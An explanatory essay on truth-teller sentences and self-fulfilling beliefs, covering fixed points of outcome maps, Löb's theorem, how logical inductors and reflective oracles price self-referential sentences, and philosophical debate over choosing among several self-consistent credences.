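# Truth-teller sentences and self-fulfilling beliefs: choosing among several self-consistent credences

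## What truth-tellers and self-fulfilling beliefs are

A truth-teller is a sentence that says of itself that it is true. The simplest example is "This sentence is true." A self-fulfilling belief is one that raises the chance of the thing believed. For example, depositors who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can bring the bank down. Logicians study truth-tellers and social scientists study self-fulfilling beliefs, mostly separately, but both find that more than one answer fits. Someone can suppose the truth-teller true or false without contradiction, and the bank survives or fails depending on which everyone expects. Comparing the answers with the facts therefore can't settle which one to choose, because either would match.

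A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. On ordinary questions like this, evidence mostly determines the credence, because people's beliefs about tomorrow's weather don't affect it. But when a belief can influence what it is about, a reasoner may know everything about how the world works and still face several credences, each of which would be exactly right once adopted. Philosophers disagree about whether anything then favours one of them and, if so, what.

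### Liars and truth-tellers

The truth-teller is related to a better-known sentence, the liar: "This sentence is not true." The liar cannot consistently be either true or not true. If it is true, then what it says is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it says is the case, so it is true.

A story about two Cambridge philosophers illustrates both the liar and the truth-teller. Saul Kripke told it in a 1975 paper on truth, and Yablo (2015) returns to it in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*. Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered that answer the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. Suppose Russell was right about all of Moore's other statements. Then Moore's "no" is a liar. If it is false, Moore has said something false, which makes the answer true.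 If it is true, none of his statements are false, which makes the answer false. If Moore had said "yes, always", his answer would have been very like a truth-teller. We can consistently suppose that it is true, since all of Moore's statements would then be true, as it says. We can also consistently suppose that it is false, since the "yes" itself would then be Moore's one false statement. As Yablo puts it, the liar's truth value is overdetermined and the truth-teller's is underdetermined.

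In *Truth and Dependence*, a master's thesis in logic, Jiang (2025) makes the contrast between the liar and the truth-teller precise by assigning each sentence a function. The function takes a supposed truth value, 1 for true or 0 for false, and returns the value the sentence would then have, given that a sentence is true if and only if what it says is the case. The liar's function swaps 1 and 0, while the truth-teller's returns each value unchanged. A value that the function returns unchanged is called a fixed point, so the liar has none and the truth-teller has two.

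An ordinary logic puzzle has exactly one self-consistent solution, or fixed point. Suppose that in a village of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, A says that exactly one of A and B is a knight, and B says that they are the same kind. Of the four possible assignments, only "A is a knight, B is a knave" is consistent, because it makes A's remark true and B's false. Jiang holds that a sentence should be called true only when its function has a single fixed point and that point is 1. On this view, the truth-teller resembles the instruction "let x be the number whose square is 4", which doesn't give x a value because 2 and −2 both qualify.

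### Prophecies and published forecasts

Merton (1948) named the social version of the subject in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, which describes the Last National Bank, a sound bank in 1932 that collapses because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Merton's definition requires the prophecy to start out false, but it matters more here that believing the prophecy makes it true. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it coming true. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), later writers rediscovered or renamed the idea, including Karl Popper, who called it the "Oedipus effect". Economists had already noticed the problem in forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was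 impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with authority and reach would change the activity it was about. Formal replies came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections in which polls draw voters towards the favourite or the underdog. They proved that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

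### The outcome map and its fixed points

The 1954 argument relies on one function, the outcome map f(p), which gives the probability of an event when the reasoner's credence in it is p (or, if a published forecast influences the event, when the forecast is p). For many events the map is flat, meaning that f(p) is the same for every p. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, as Merton remarks, do not influence its orbit. The map rises where belief makes the event more likely, as with bank runs, and falls where belief makes it less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic brings drivers onto a road. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) attributes the difference to whether people are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, or "hermits", who do the opposite.

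The outcome map f can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the credence p on the horizontal axis and the probability f(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Credence and probability are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Wherever the curve meets this diagonal, f(p) = p, and that p is a fixed point, or self-consistent credence. A reasoner who knows the outcome map and holds any other credence can see that it is wrong. Moving to f(p) may not correct the error, because the move can change the probability again.

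Simon's proof that the curve must meet the diagonal is close to a drawing exercise. You cannot draw a line from the left edge of the square, at height f(0), to the right edge, at height f(1), without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1, and a continuous quantity cannot change sign without passing through zero. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities and the picture needs more dimensions. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, of which the pencil exercise is the one-dimensional case, still guarantees at least one fixed point for any continuous f.

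Palacio-Vera points out that even if a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may never find it, because doing so requires knowing the whole function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. The existence result also depends on its setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data.

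Without continuity the proof breaks down. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, contains a liar for credences: a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability below 50%. Its outcome map is 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 upwards. The curve jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 and meets it nowhere, so every definite credence is wrong as soon as anyone holds it. (The paper's own reasoner, a logical inductor, ends up with probabilities so near the threshold that no efficient test can tell which side they are on.)

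A forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get around the jump, at least approximately, but no longer commits to a single credence. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and the sentence concerns the announced number. The sentence is then true half the time, while the forecasts average 0.4995. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved more generally that there are efficient ways to find randomised predictions that match outcomes on average, even across many chosen subgroups at once, whatever the shape of the outcome map.

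The number of fixed points depends on the slope of f. Suppose that f(p) never changes by more than a fixed fraction L of the change in p, with L below 1. For a smooth curve, this means the slope never exceeds L in size. If p and q were both fixed points, then |p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q|, which is impossible unless p = q. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one fixed point exists, and applying f repeatedly leads towards it from any start. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, higher confidence makes the outcome more likely, but starting at 0.9 gives 0.65, then 0.525, then 0.4625, approaching the only fixed point, 0.4. So a belief can be self-fulfilling in a loose sense even when there is only one self-consistent credence. Two fixed points require a stronger influence, with an average slope of 1 between them, because f(p) must rise by exactly as much as p.

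An outcome map can have no fixed point (as in the credence version of the liar), one (as in the comet example), or several. If its curve runs along the diagonal for a stretch, every point on that stretch is a fixed point, so the map has a continuum of them.

### Three running cases

The plain truth-teller does not mention anyone's beliefs, so its function takes only the values 0 and 1. The threshold truth-teller, "My credence in this sentence is above 1/2," does mention credence. It is the mirror image of the liar in *Logical Induction*. Its outcome map is 0 for every credence p up to and including 0.5, and 1 for every p above it. A reasoner with a credence of 0.7 makes the sentence true and, on noticing this, should raise that credence to 1. If the credence is 0.3, the sentence is false, and a reasoner who notices this should lower it to 0. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the map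 jumps at 0.5, but the map still has two fixed points, 0 and 1.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised the case known as the Leap. Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence that he will clear it. If his credence is 0.37, for example, his chance is 0.37. The outcome map is therefore f(p) = p, and every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point.

The bank run comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take the forecast into account when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

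f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the fixed points. For the same bank and depositors, a forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run, and a forecast of 90% produces a 90% chance. Any other forecast differs from the probability it produces. If the newspaper prints 0%, the probability of a run is 8.1%; if it prints 30%, the probability is 24.6%; and if it prints 70%, the probability is 71.8%. Brouwer's theorem applies because the curve is continuous, but Banach's does not, because the slope of 1.225 at 0.6 means the function is not a contraction.

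In the bank run, unlike the Leap, the forecast is a public report, so the forecaster can print 30% while privately believing 24.6%. Bob can't separate report from belief in this way, because his credence itself affects the jump. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat the fixed point as a standard of honesty. A report is a fixed point when it equals what the forecaster believes, given that the report has gone out. Readers can rely on such a forecast, whereas they would learn nothing useful about the bank from the printed number if p and f(p) could differ by any amount.

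### Henkin's sentence

Some sentences look like truth-tellers but turn out to have a settled truth value. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a formula of arithmetic that means, in effect, "This sentence is provable" is itself provable. Here "provable" means derivable in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Both answers seem consistent. If the sentence is provable, it is true, and if it is not provable, it is false, and a sound system should not prove it.

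A Henkin sentence is equivalent, within Peano arithmetic, to the statement that it is provable there. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that such a sentence is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, his theorem is that Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S" only if it can prove S. The equivalence lets Peano arithmetic prove this conditional for a Henkin sentence, so it also proves the sentence.

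Halbach and Visser set out the short proof step by step in *The Henkin Sentence*. Assume that the system proves "if S is provable, then S". Gödel's method for building self-referential formulas gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Now suppose, reasoning inside the system, that L is provable. Then "L is provable" is itself provable. So is "if L is provable, then S", because L is equivalent to it. Therefore S is provable, and by the initial assumption, S. This shows that if L is provable, then S, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L, so it also proves that L is provable, and S follows.

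The second answer, "unprovable and false", looked consistent only because nobody had yet worked out what the rules of proof imply. Every sentence that is equivalent to its own provability is provably equivalent to 0 = 0, so there is never a second solution. Georg Kreisel had produced a refutable version in 1953, but he used an artificial notion of provability, which in Henkin's simplified form amounts to "provable, and not this very formula". Henkin rejected such substitutes because they express something other than provability. By contrast, Halbach and Visser note that if one replaces provability with truth for a restricted class of arithmetical sentences, whether the resulting truth-teller is provable, refutable or neither depends on details such as how one codes sentences as numbers.

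## Why betting tests accept every self-consistent credence

Löb's theorem settles whether Henkin's sentence is true, but no such theorem settles how likely Bob is to clear the chasm or how likely the bank is to suffer a run. When logic and evidence leave a credence open, philosophers often turn to betting. They treat the credence as a price, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that pays $1 if it rains. The credence fails the test if an opponent can reliably make money from it. Such tests rule out most credences in the bank run, but they accept every fixed point.

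### One bet on the bank run

Suppose the newspaper prints 0.5 as the probability of a run, and also trades shares at 50 cents that pay $1 if the run happens. The outcome map gives f(0.5) = 0.476, so each share is worth 47.6 cents on average, and anyone who sells one to the newspaper gains an average of 2.4 cents. If the newspaper prints 0.7 and trades at 70 cents instead, a buyer gains 1.8 cents on average. In general, a buyer gains f(p) − p on average and a seller loses the same amount, so the average gain is zero for both exactly when p is a fixed point.

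The table gives the buyer's average gain per share, in cents, at several prices. A minus sign means that the seller gains.

| Price | Bank run | Threshold truth-teller | The Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −5.4 | −30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1.8 | +30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.4 | 0 | 0 |

It makes no difference how much the opponent knows. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.1 and a trader knows the whole outcome map, including that 0.9 would also have come out right. The trader still can't profit from knowing this, because shares cost 10 cents and the chance of a run, now that the newspaper has printed 0.1, is 10%. Bets pay according to what happens after the published forecast, not what would have happened after a different one.

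An average gain of 2.4 cents on one share is a weak exploit, since the seller could easily lose. Repetition makes the gain reliable. If runs on 10,000 such banks were independent, a trader who sold one share for each bank at 50 cents would expect to gain $240, with a standard deviation of about $50.

The traditional test has a stricter standard for finding fault. It requires a Dutch book, a set of bets that costs the reasoner money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books around 1930 to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. But a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in a run and 0.5 in no run obeys those laws. Whatever bets an opponent makes at these prices, there is an outcome in which the reasoner doesn't lose. So the traditional test, which checks whether credences fit together, also accepts 0.5. Finding fault with 0.5 takes an opponent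 who knows the outcome map and bets repeatedly.

### The logical induction criterion

For truth-tellers and liars, the test has to apply to sentences of logic, but the Dutch book is too strict for these because nobody can pass it without knowing every logical truth. De Finetti's bookmaker can guarantee a profit if he knows just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then it is a 7 in every consistent possibility, and a reasoner who charges 10 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 is certain to lose 90 cents on each share sold.

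*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, addresses this problem by requiring only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

Each day, a deductive process adds a finite number of sentences to a list. One can picture the process as a community of mathematicians publishing machine-checked proofs. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

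The reasoner is a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence every day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner currently gives the sentence a probability of 75%.

The opponents are computer programs called traders. On day n, a trader must compute how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, within a time limit that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These numbers can depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but only continuously. For example, a trader can't switch abruptly from buying one share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents. It has to reduce its purchases gradually as the price rises, though it can do so over a very narrow price range.

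Traders' orders must change continuously with price because of the credence version of the liar, which in a market is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly, they would all buy below 50 cents and all sell at 50 cents or above, so no price would balance their orders. A trader whose orders change continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at another, must do neither at some price in between. The restriction can also be stated as traders seeing prices only to finite precision.

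Many shares have no settled value yet, so a trader's plausible net worths are what its cash and shares would be worth under each assignment of true and false that agrees with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, its plausible net worths never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Suppose a market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader could until then lose everything it has spent, which is at most 50 cents times t. After that it gains 50 cents every day with no further risk.

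A trader can also exploit a market using shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Someone who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on a bundle worth at least $10 under every truth assignment that respects the proof, even though nobody will ever find out which of the two is true.

A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor. This criterion concerns only the long run. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on the 23rd day is still a logical inductor, because it loses only a finite amount on one bad day. So the criterion doesn't determine what to believe about a single truth-teller on a single day, but it can constrain beliefs about a sequence of truth-tellers, one for each day.

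### How MarketMaker finds prices

It isn't obvious that a logical inductor exists, because the traders' orders depend on today's prices, and those prices must be chosen so that the orders bring no profit. *Logical Induction* resolves this circularity with a routine called MarketMaker, which takes a single trader and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

Suppose the trader deals in a finite list of sentences today. Given any list of prices, we can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, then replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. This adjustment is a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves each sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it for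 nothing, so it can't gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give the prices, and they might not be fractions that a computer can write exactly. MarketMaker therefore goes through the lists of fractional prices one by one and stops at the first that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every assignment of truth values. Because the trader's orders are continuous, some list close to the exact solution must pass. Over all days the trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1.

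A second routine, TradingFirm, merges all the efficient traders into one. It numbers them, makes a copy of each one for every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). On day n only the first n traders take part. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose at most $2 on everything else. MarketMaker then sets prices against the firm, and the result is a logical inductor.

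MarketMaker uses only the traders' orders to set prices and doesn't check whether a sentence is about its own price, so the prices this procedure leaves unchanged are not fixed points of an outcome map. But when a sentence is about its own price, the traders' orders reflect the outcome map. Suppose the only trader has learned how liars work, and buys ½ − p shares of today's liar at price p, where a negative number means selling. The adjustment takes p to p + (½ − p), which is always ½, so ½ is the only price left unchanged. If the trader has instead learned how threshold truth-tellers work, and buys p − ½ shares of one, the adjustment takes p to 2p − ½, cut off at 0 and 1, and leaves the prices 0, ½ and 1 unchanged. The trader can't gain at any of these three prices. At 0.7, the trader would buy 0.2 shares and could gain 6 cents, which is more than MarketMaker allows from day 5 onwards. MarketMaker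 chooses whichever acceptable price comes first in its list of fractions.

### Only one price survives for the liar

The example had one trader. The Paradox Resistance theorem in *Logical Induction* covers a full logical inductor. Given a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the day-n liar is a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is below p. By the theorem, this price converges to p as n increases.

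The proof uses an earlier result, Affine Provability Induction. Suppose a trader can efficiently describe a limited-size bundle of shares and cash for each day, with quantities that vary continuously with the prices. If each bundle has the same value under every assignment consistent with the axioms, the bundles' market prices must approach their values over time. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying underpriced bundles or selling overpriced ones and waiting for proofs to establish their value.

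To apply this to the liar, let s be the size of an order that is 0 when the price is p or more, and that grows to 1 as the price falls to 1/n below p. Whenever s is above 0, the price is below p, so the liar is true and a share is worth exactly $1. Hence

s × (1 − value of the share) = 0

under every consistent assignment. The theorem on bundles then gives

s × (1 − price of the share) → 0.

Suppose the price were below p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days. From some point on, s would equal 1 on those days, so the price would have to approach 1. This is a contradiction, because these prices are all below p, and p is less than 1. The same reasoning with selling in place of buying rules out prices that stay above p by a fixed margin.

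So bets push the price towards p from both sides. With a threshold of 0.8, about 80% of the liars are true in the long run, at least in the sense that the running average keeps returning to 80%.

### The truth-teller leaves three

Reversing the sentence gives the truth-teller, which for each day n is true if and only if its price on day n is above ½. The following result is derived from the paper's theorems, not quoted from the paper.

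Let s be 0 when the price is ½ or less, growing to 1 as the price rises to 1/n above ½. Whenever s is above 0, the truth-teller is true, so the bundle on which the liar's proof relied is again worth 0 under every consistent assignment, and again

s × (1 − price) → 0.

If the price exceeds ½ by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, then on those days it must approach 1. This is possible for the truth-teller because 1 is above ½, though it was impossible for the liar. An inductor that holds the price at 0.7 will lose 30 cents a share to buyers until it raises the price, and once the price is close to 1, buyers have almost nothing left to gain. By the symmetric argument, prices that stay below ½ by a fixed margin must approach 0. The price can therefore keep returning only to values near 0, ½ and 1.

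This shows which prices the criterion excludes, but not that inductors end up at 0 or at 1. Showing that takes a construction, for which two more of the paper's theorems are enough. Provability Induction states that an inductor's prices for a sequence of theorems that is easy to write down approach 1 in time, however long the proofs are. Closure under Finite Perturbations, the result about ruining the 23rd day, states that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves a logical inductor.

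Any logical inductor Q can be used to build a second market, P, that copies Q's prices with one exception. On day n, if Q prices P's truth-teller for that day below 0.6, P prices it at 0.6. Because of this floor, all of P's truth-tellers are true, and each can be proved in Peano arithmetic by working through the computation of its price. They therefore form a sequence of theorems that is easy to write down, so by Provability Induction Q's prices for them approach 1. From some day on, Q's prices for them stay above 0.6, so P no longer uses the floor. P then differs from Q on only finitely many days, so P is also a logical inductor, and its prices for its own truth-tellers approach 1.

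With a ceiling of 0.4 in place of the floor, the same steps give an inductor whose truth-tellers are all false and whose prices for them approach 0. If we impose the floor on even days and the ceiling on odd days, the inductor treats the truth-teller as true every other day, forever, and no trader can profit from the alternation. An inductor can't keep alternating between high and low prices for a single sentence, because a trader would buy at the low price and sell at the high one. But each day's truth-teller is a new sentence, so shares bought in one can't be sold as shares in another.

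The market with the floor and the market with the ceiling both agree with Q on all but finitely many days, so they also agree with each other on all but finitely many days. The two families of truth-tellers differ in which program their sentences name. Q ends up pricing one family near 1 and the other near 0, even though from some day on each sentence in both families is true if and only if Q prices it above ½. Halbach and Visser found something similar for arithmetical truth-tellers, whose status can depend on details of how one codes them.

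### Prices that hover at one half

The criterion also allows the remaining price, ½, even though it is not a fixed point. A trader could try to exploit it by selling whenever the price is ½ or less and buying whenever it is more, but that strategy switches abruptly, so it isn't a legitimate trader. A continuous version trades very little when the price is extremely close to ½, and the market can always move the price closer to ½ than the trader can detect.

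The criterion does not exclude hovering at ½. The argument is again a derivation, from two facts in *Logical Induction*: the merged firm exploits any market that some efficient trader exploits, and its plausible net worth never falls below −$2.

We can construct a market by holding the price of each day's truth-teller at ½ and letting MarketMaker set all the other prices, so that on day n the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on the other sentences. We then examine the firm's order for the truth-teller.

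- If the firm buys, or doesn't trade, leave the price at exactly ½. The sentence is false and the shares are worthless.
- If the firm sells, raise the price by a tiny amount, small enough that the firm still sells and that its gains elsewhere stay within the limit. The sentence is now true, and the firm owes $1 on each share it sold for about 50 cents.

Either way, the firm loses about 50 cents on every truth-teller share it trades. It gains less than $1 on everything else, and its budget keeps its net worth above −$2 under the true assignment. Its total losses on truth-tellers therefore can't exceed $3, so it can only ever trade about six of these shares. Before the proofs come in, other assignments may still look plausible, and the firm may seem to have won its bets under some of them, but its gains would be at most about $3 on those six or so shares, plus the dollar from other sentences.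 Since the firm's plausible net worth has an upper limit, no efficient trader exploits this market. The market is therefore a logical inductor, and its price for the truth-teller converges to ½.

So the betting test is more lenient than the requirement of self-consistency. Besides 0 and 1, it accepts a price of about 50 cents, which is off by about 50 cents every day because the share is always worth either nothing or $1. Someone who could read the price to full precision would know which. The test accepts this extra price because of the continuity rule, which is necessary for the market to have any price for liar sentences. A betting test that allowed perfectly precise traders would reject ½ for the truth-teller, but no market could pass that test.

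The bank run has no jump, so this complication doesn't arise. To fit it into the framework, we can replace the run with a number defined as f applied to the market's expectation of that number on the same day. The paper defines such expectations through the prices of sentences like "this number is greater than 0.3" and proves a version of the theorem on bundles for them. That theorem implies that e − f(e) approaches 0, where e is the market's expectation. For the newspaper's bank, this difference is 1.5(e − 0.1)(e − 0.6)(e − 0.9), so the expectation can settle only at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. For the Leap, f(e) = e, so the difference is 0 whatever the market does, and the condition rules out no value from 0 to 1.

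### What decides the price in practice

Any particular logical inductor gives definite prices, because it is a program that has to output something. If the outcome map is continuous and has several fixed points, the inductor ends up close to one or more of them. Nothing in the criterion draws it more strongly to one fixed point than to another, such as 0.1 rather than 0.83, or rules out a point that the slightest disturbance would upset. Different inductors give different values, and all of them satisfy the criterion equally.

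Which self-consistent credence the algorithm settles on depends on how it is written. *Logical Induction* leaves two choices open, the order in which TradingFirm numbers the traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries fractions. The numbering matters because it fixes the traders' weights. In the example with a single trader that recognizes truth-tellers, the order of the fractions alone decided between 0, ½ and 1.

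For example, suppose a market has just two traders, an optimist who buys one share of every truth-teller and a pessimist who sells one, whatever the price. Suppose a proof settles each day's sentence before the next day begins. If the optimist has weight ¼ and the pessimist ⅛, their combined order is to buy ⅛ of a share at any price. The only price that MarketMaker's adjustment leaves unchanged is then 1, which makes the truth-teller true. If the weights are swapped, the only such price is 0, which makes it false.

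An inductor's initial weights usually matter less over time because traders with bad strategies lose their budgets, but here neither trader loses money. When the price is 1, the optimist buys for $1 a share that pays $1, and the pessimist sells at $1 and pays out $1. Both break even every day, so experience never corrects any imbalance in the weights the programmer chose. One could work out which weightings lead to which fixed points, but the answer would reflect the programmer's choices. It would be a reason to prefer one credence only if there were an independent case for one weighting, such as a preference for simpler traders.

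Averaging the candidates doesn't help either. A newspaper that averages 10% and 90% for the bank run prints 50%, and is wrong by 2.4 points. Averaging whole inductors can also fail, since the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. In *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, SamEisenstat asked whether a mixture of two inductors' limiting prices is at least always the limiting prices of some inductor. A reply pointed out that there are too few inductors. Each one is a computer program, so there are only countably many, while two numbers can be mixed in uncountably many proportions. So in the Leap, where betting tests rule out no credence, most of the credences between 0 and 1 are not the limit of any computable market.

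### Reflective oracles

The same freedom also appears in settings without bets. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a foundation for game theory in which players can reason about other players who are reasoning about them. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?" The programs may toss coins and consult the oracle. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that reflective oracles let algorithms predict their own behaviour,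 which the usual diagonal arguments would forbid.

A program can imitate the liar sentence by asking the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability above ½, then outputting 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. If the oracle said yes with probability above ½, the program would output 1 with probability below ½, and the oracle would have to say no for certain, which is a contradiction. If the oracle said yes with probability below ½, it would have to say yes for certain, which is also a contradiction. So it must say yes with probability exactly ½.

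A truth-teller program queries the oracle with the same question and outputs the answer. The oracle can always answer yes, which makes the program always output 1, or always answer no, which makes it always output 0. It can also answer by tossing a fair coin. All three meet the definition, and we can fix any one of them and use the fixed-point theorem to fill in the oracle's answers to every other question. The oracle's probability of answering yes is then 1, 0 or ½, the same three values that a logical inductor can give to the threshold truth-teller.

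Game theory has the same freedom. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep left, then keeps to the side the other is predicted to choose. Both keep left under one reflective oracle and right under another. Each driver predicts the other correctly in both cases, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favour either side.

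## The view that any self-consistent credence is allowed

Some philosophers think that when a belief is self-fulfilling, every fixed point (self-consistent credence) is acceptable, just as two drivers who both keep left reason no worse than two who both keep right. On their view, this is why every fixed point passes betting tests, and nobody needs a further rule for choosing among them. This view is called permissive because it holds that the same evidence can support more than one attitude.

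### What the usual rules already settle

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber calls choosing among fixed points the "fixed point selection problem". It arises after the ordinary rules of credence have ruled out credences that aren't fixed points. Under the main rule, David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980), if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance. Suppose a forecaster publishes her exact credence c that there will be a run on the bank. She knows c and the outcome map f, so she can work out that the chance of a run is f(c). Her credence should therefore be f(c), so she breaks the rule unless c = f(c).

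For the newspaper's bank, the permissive view allows credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. More research on the bank wouldn't favour any of the three, because she already knows how depositors respond to every possible forecast. Anyone who tells her that 0.1 is right and 0.9 is wrong must be relying on some requirement other than fitting the facts, and the permissive view holds that rationality includes no such requirement.

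In the 2013 paper "Epistemic Decision Theory", Hilary Greaves describes two conflicting intuitions about the Leap. The first is that Bob should be certain one way or the other, because only a credence of 0 or 1 can exactly match what happens. The second is that any credence is allowed, because Bob judges his prospects correctly whichever one he holds. The permissive view accepts the second intuition.

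Reaber considers two possible further rules: hold the fixed point nearest to 1/2, or the one farthest from it. The "nearest" rule picks 0.6 for the bank run and 0.5 for the Leap, but leaves a tie between 0 and 1 for the threshold truth-teller. The "farthest" rule ends in a tie in all three cases. Ties are not a very serious objection, since a rule that narrows the options to two is still useful.

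Reaber's other worry is that a rule for choosing among credences could conflict with experience. Suppose a forecaster has dealt with fifty banks like this one and ended up at 0.6 every time. She has good reason to expect that she will end up at 0.6 for the fifty-first, and so that the chance of a run will be 0.6. It would be strange if a rule then obliged her to abandon 0.6 when she prints her forecast. But the same reasoning might excuse someone with a long record of landing on credences that aren't fixed points, and Reaber concedes that these arguments are weak. He is only inclined to think that there is no informative answer about which credence rationality requires.

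It is also unclear how anyone reaches a fixed point. No new evidence moves the forecaster to 0.9, so the change seems to have no basis. Reaber defends such "spontaneous" changes of belief on two grounds. First, someone whose credence isn't at a fixed point is irrational if she stays there, so one would hope that she could at least move to a fixed point without being irrational. Second, a ban on moving would need some purpose, which can't be truth, accuracy, reliability or calibration.

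### Greaves's deliberational theory

Greaves also sets out a theory that implies the second intuition. It treats Bob's possible credences as options whose accuracy he is trying to maximise. Bob begins with some opinion about which credence he will adopt. He works out how accurate each option would be, shifts his opinion towards the options that are more accurate than average, and repeats this until nothing changes. Greaves also considers evidential and causal theories, which rank the options without this repeated revision.

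We can measure accuracy by Brier loss. If Bob adopts credence x, he clears the chasm with chance x and incurs a loss of (1 − x)², or he falls with chance 1 − x and incurs a loss of x². His expected loss is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when x is 0.5.

Suppose Bob is considering only three credences, and thinks he will adopt 0 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.5, and 1 with probability 0.3. The average expected loss is 0.125. Credences 0 and 1 do better than that and 0.5 does worse, so he shifts probability away from 0.5. If he splits all of that probability evenly between 0 and 1, he ends up with probability 0.45 of adopting 0 and 0.55 of adopting 1. Both credences have an expected loss of zero, so he has no reason to revise further and stops deliberating.

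Bob still hasn't decided which extreme credence to adopt, but his credence that he will clear the chasm is now 0.55. He is sure to clear it if he adopts 1 and sure to fall if he adopts 0, so his credence is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55. If he had shifted the probability in proportion to what the extremes already had, he would have stopped at 0.6. Every mixture of the two extremes is a resting point, so every number from 0 to 1 is allowed. Frank Arntzenius, whose decision theory Greaves adapts, adds a rule for picking the best resting point, but it doesn't choose between them here because they all have the same expected loss.

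This is weaker support for the permissive view than it looks. On the theory, Bob's state has no loss because neither of the credences he might adopt has any. But if he starts with a credence of 0.55, his expected loss is 0.2475, and he stays at a credence he would never have chosen.

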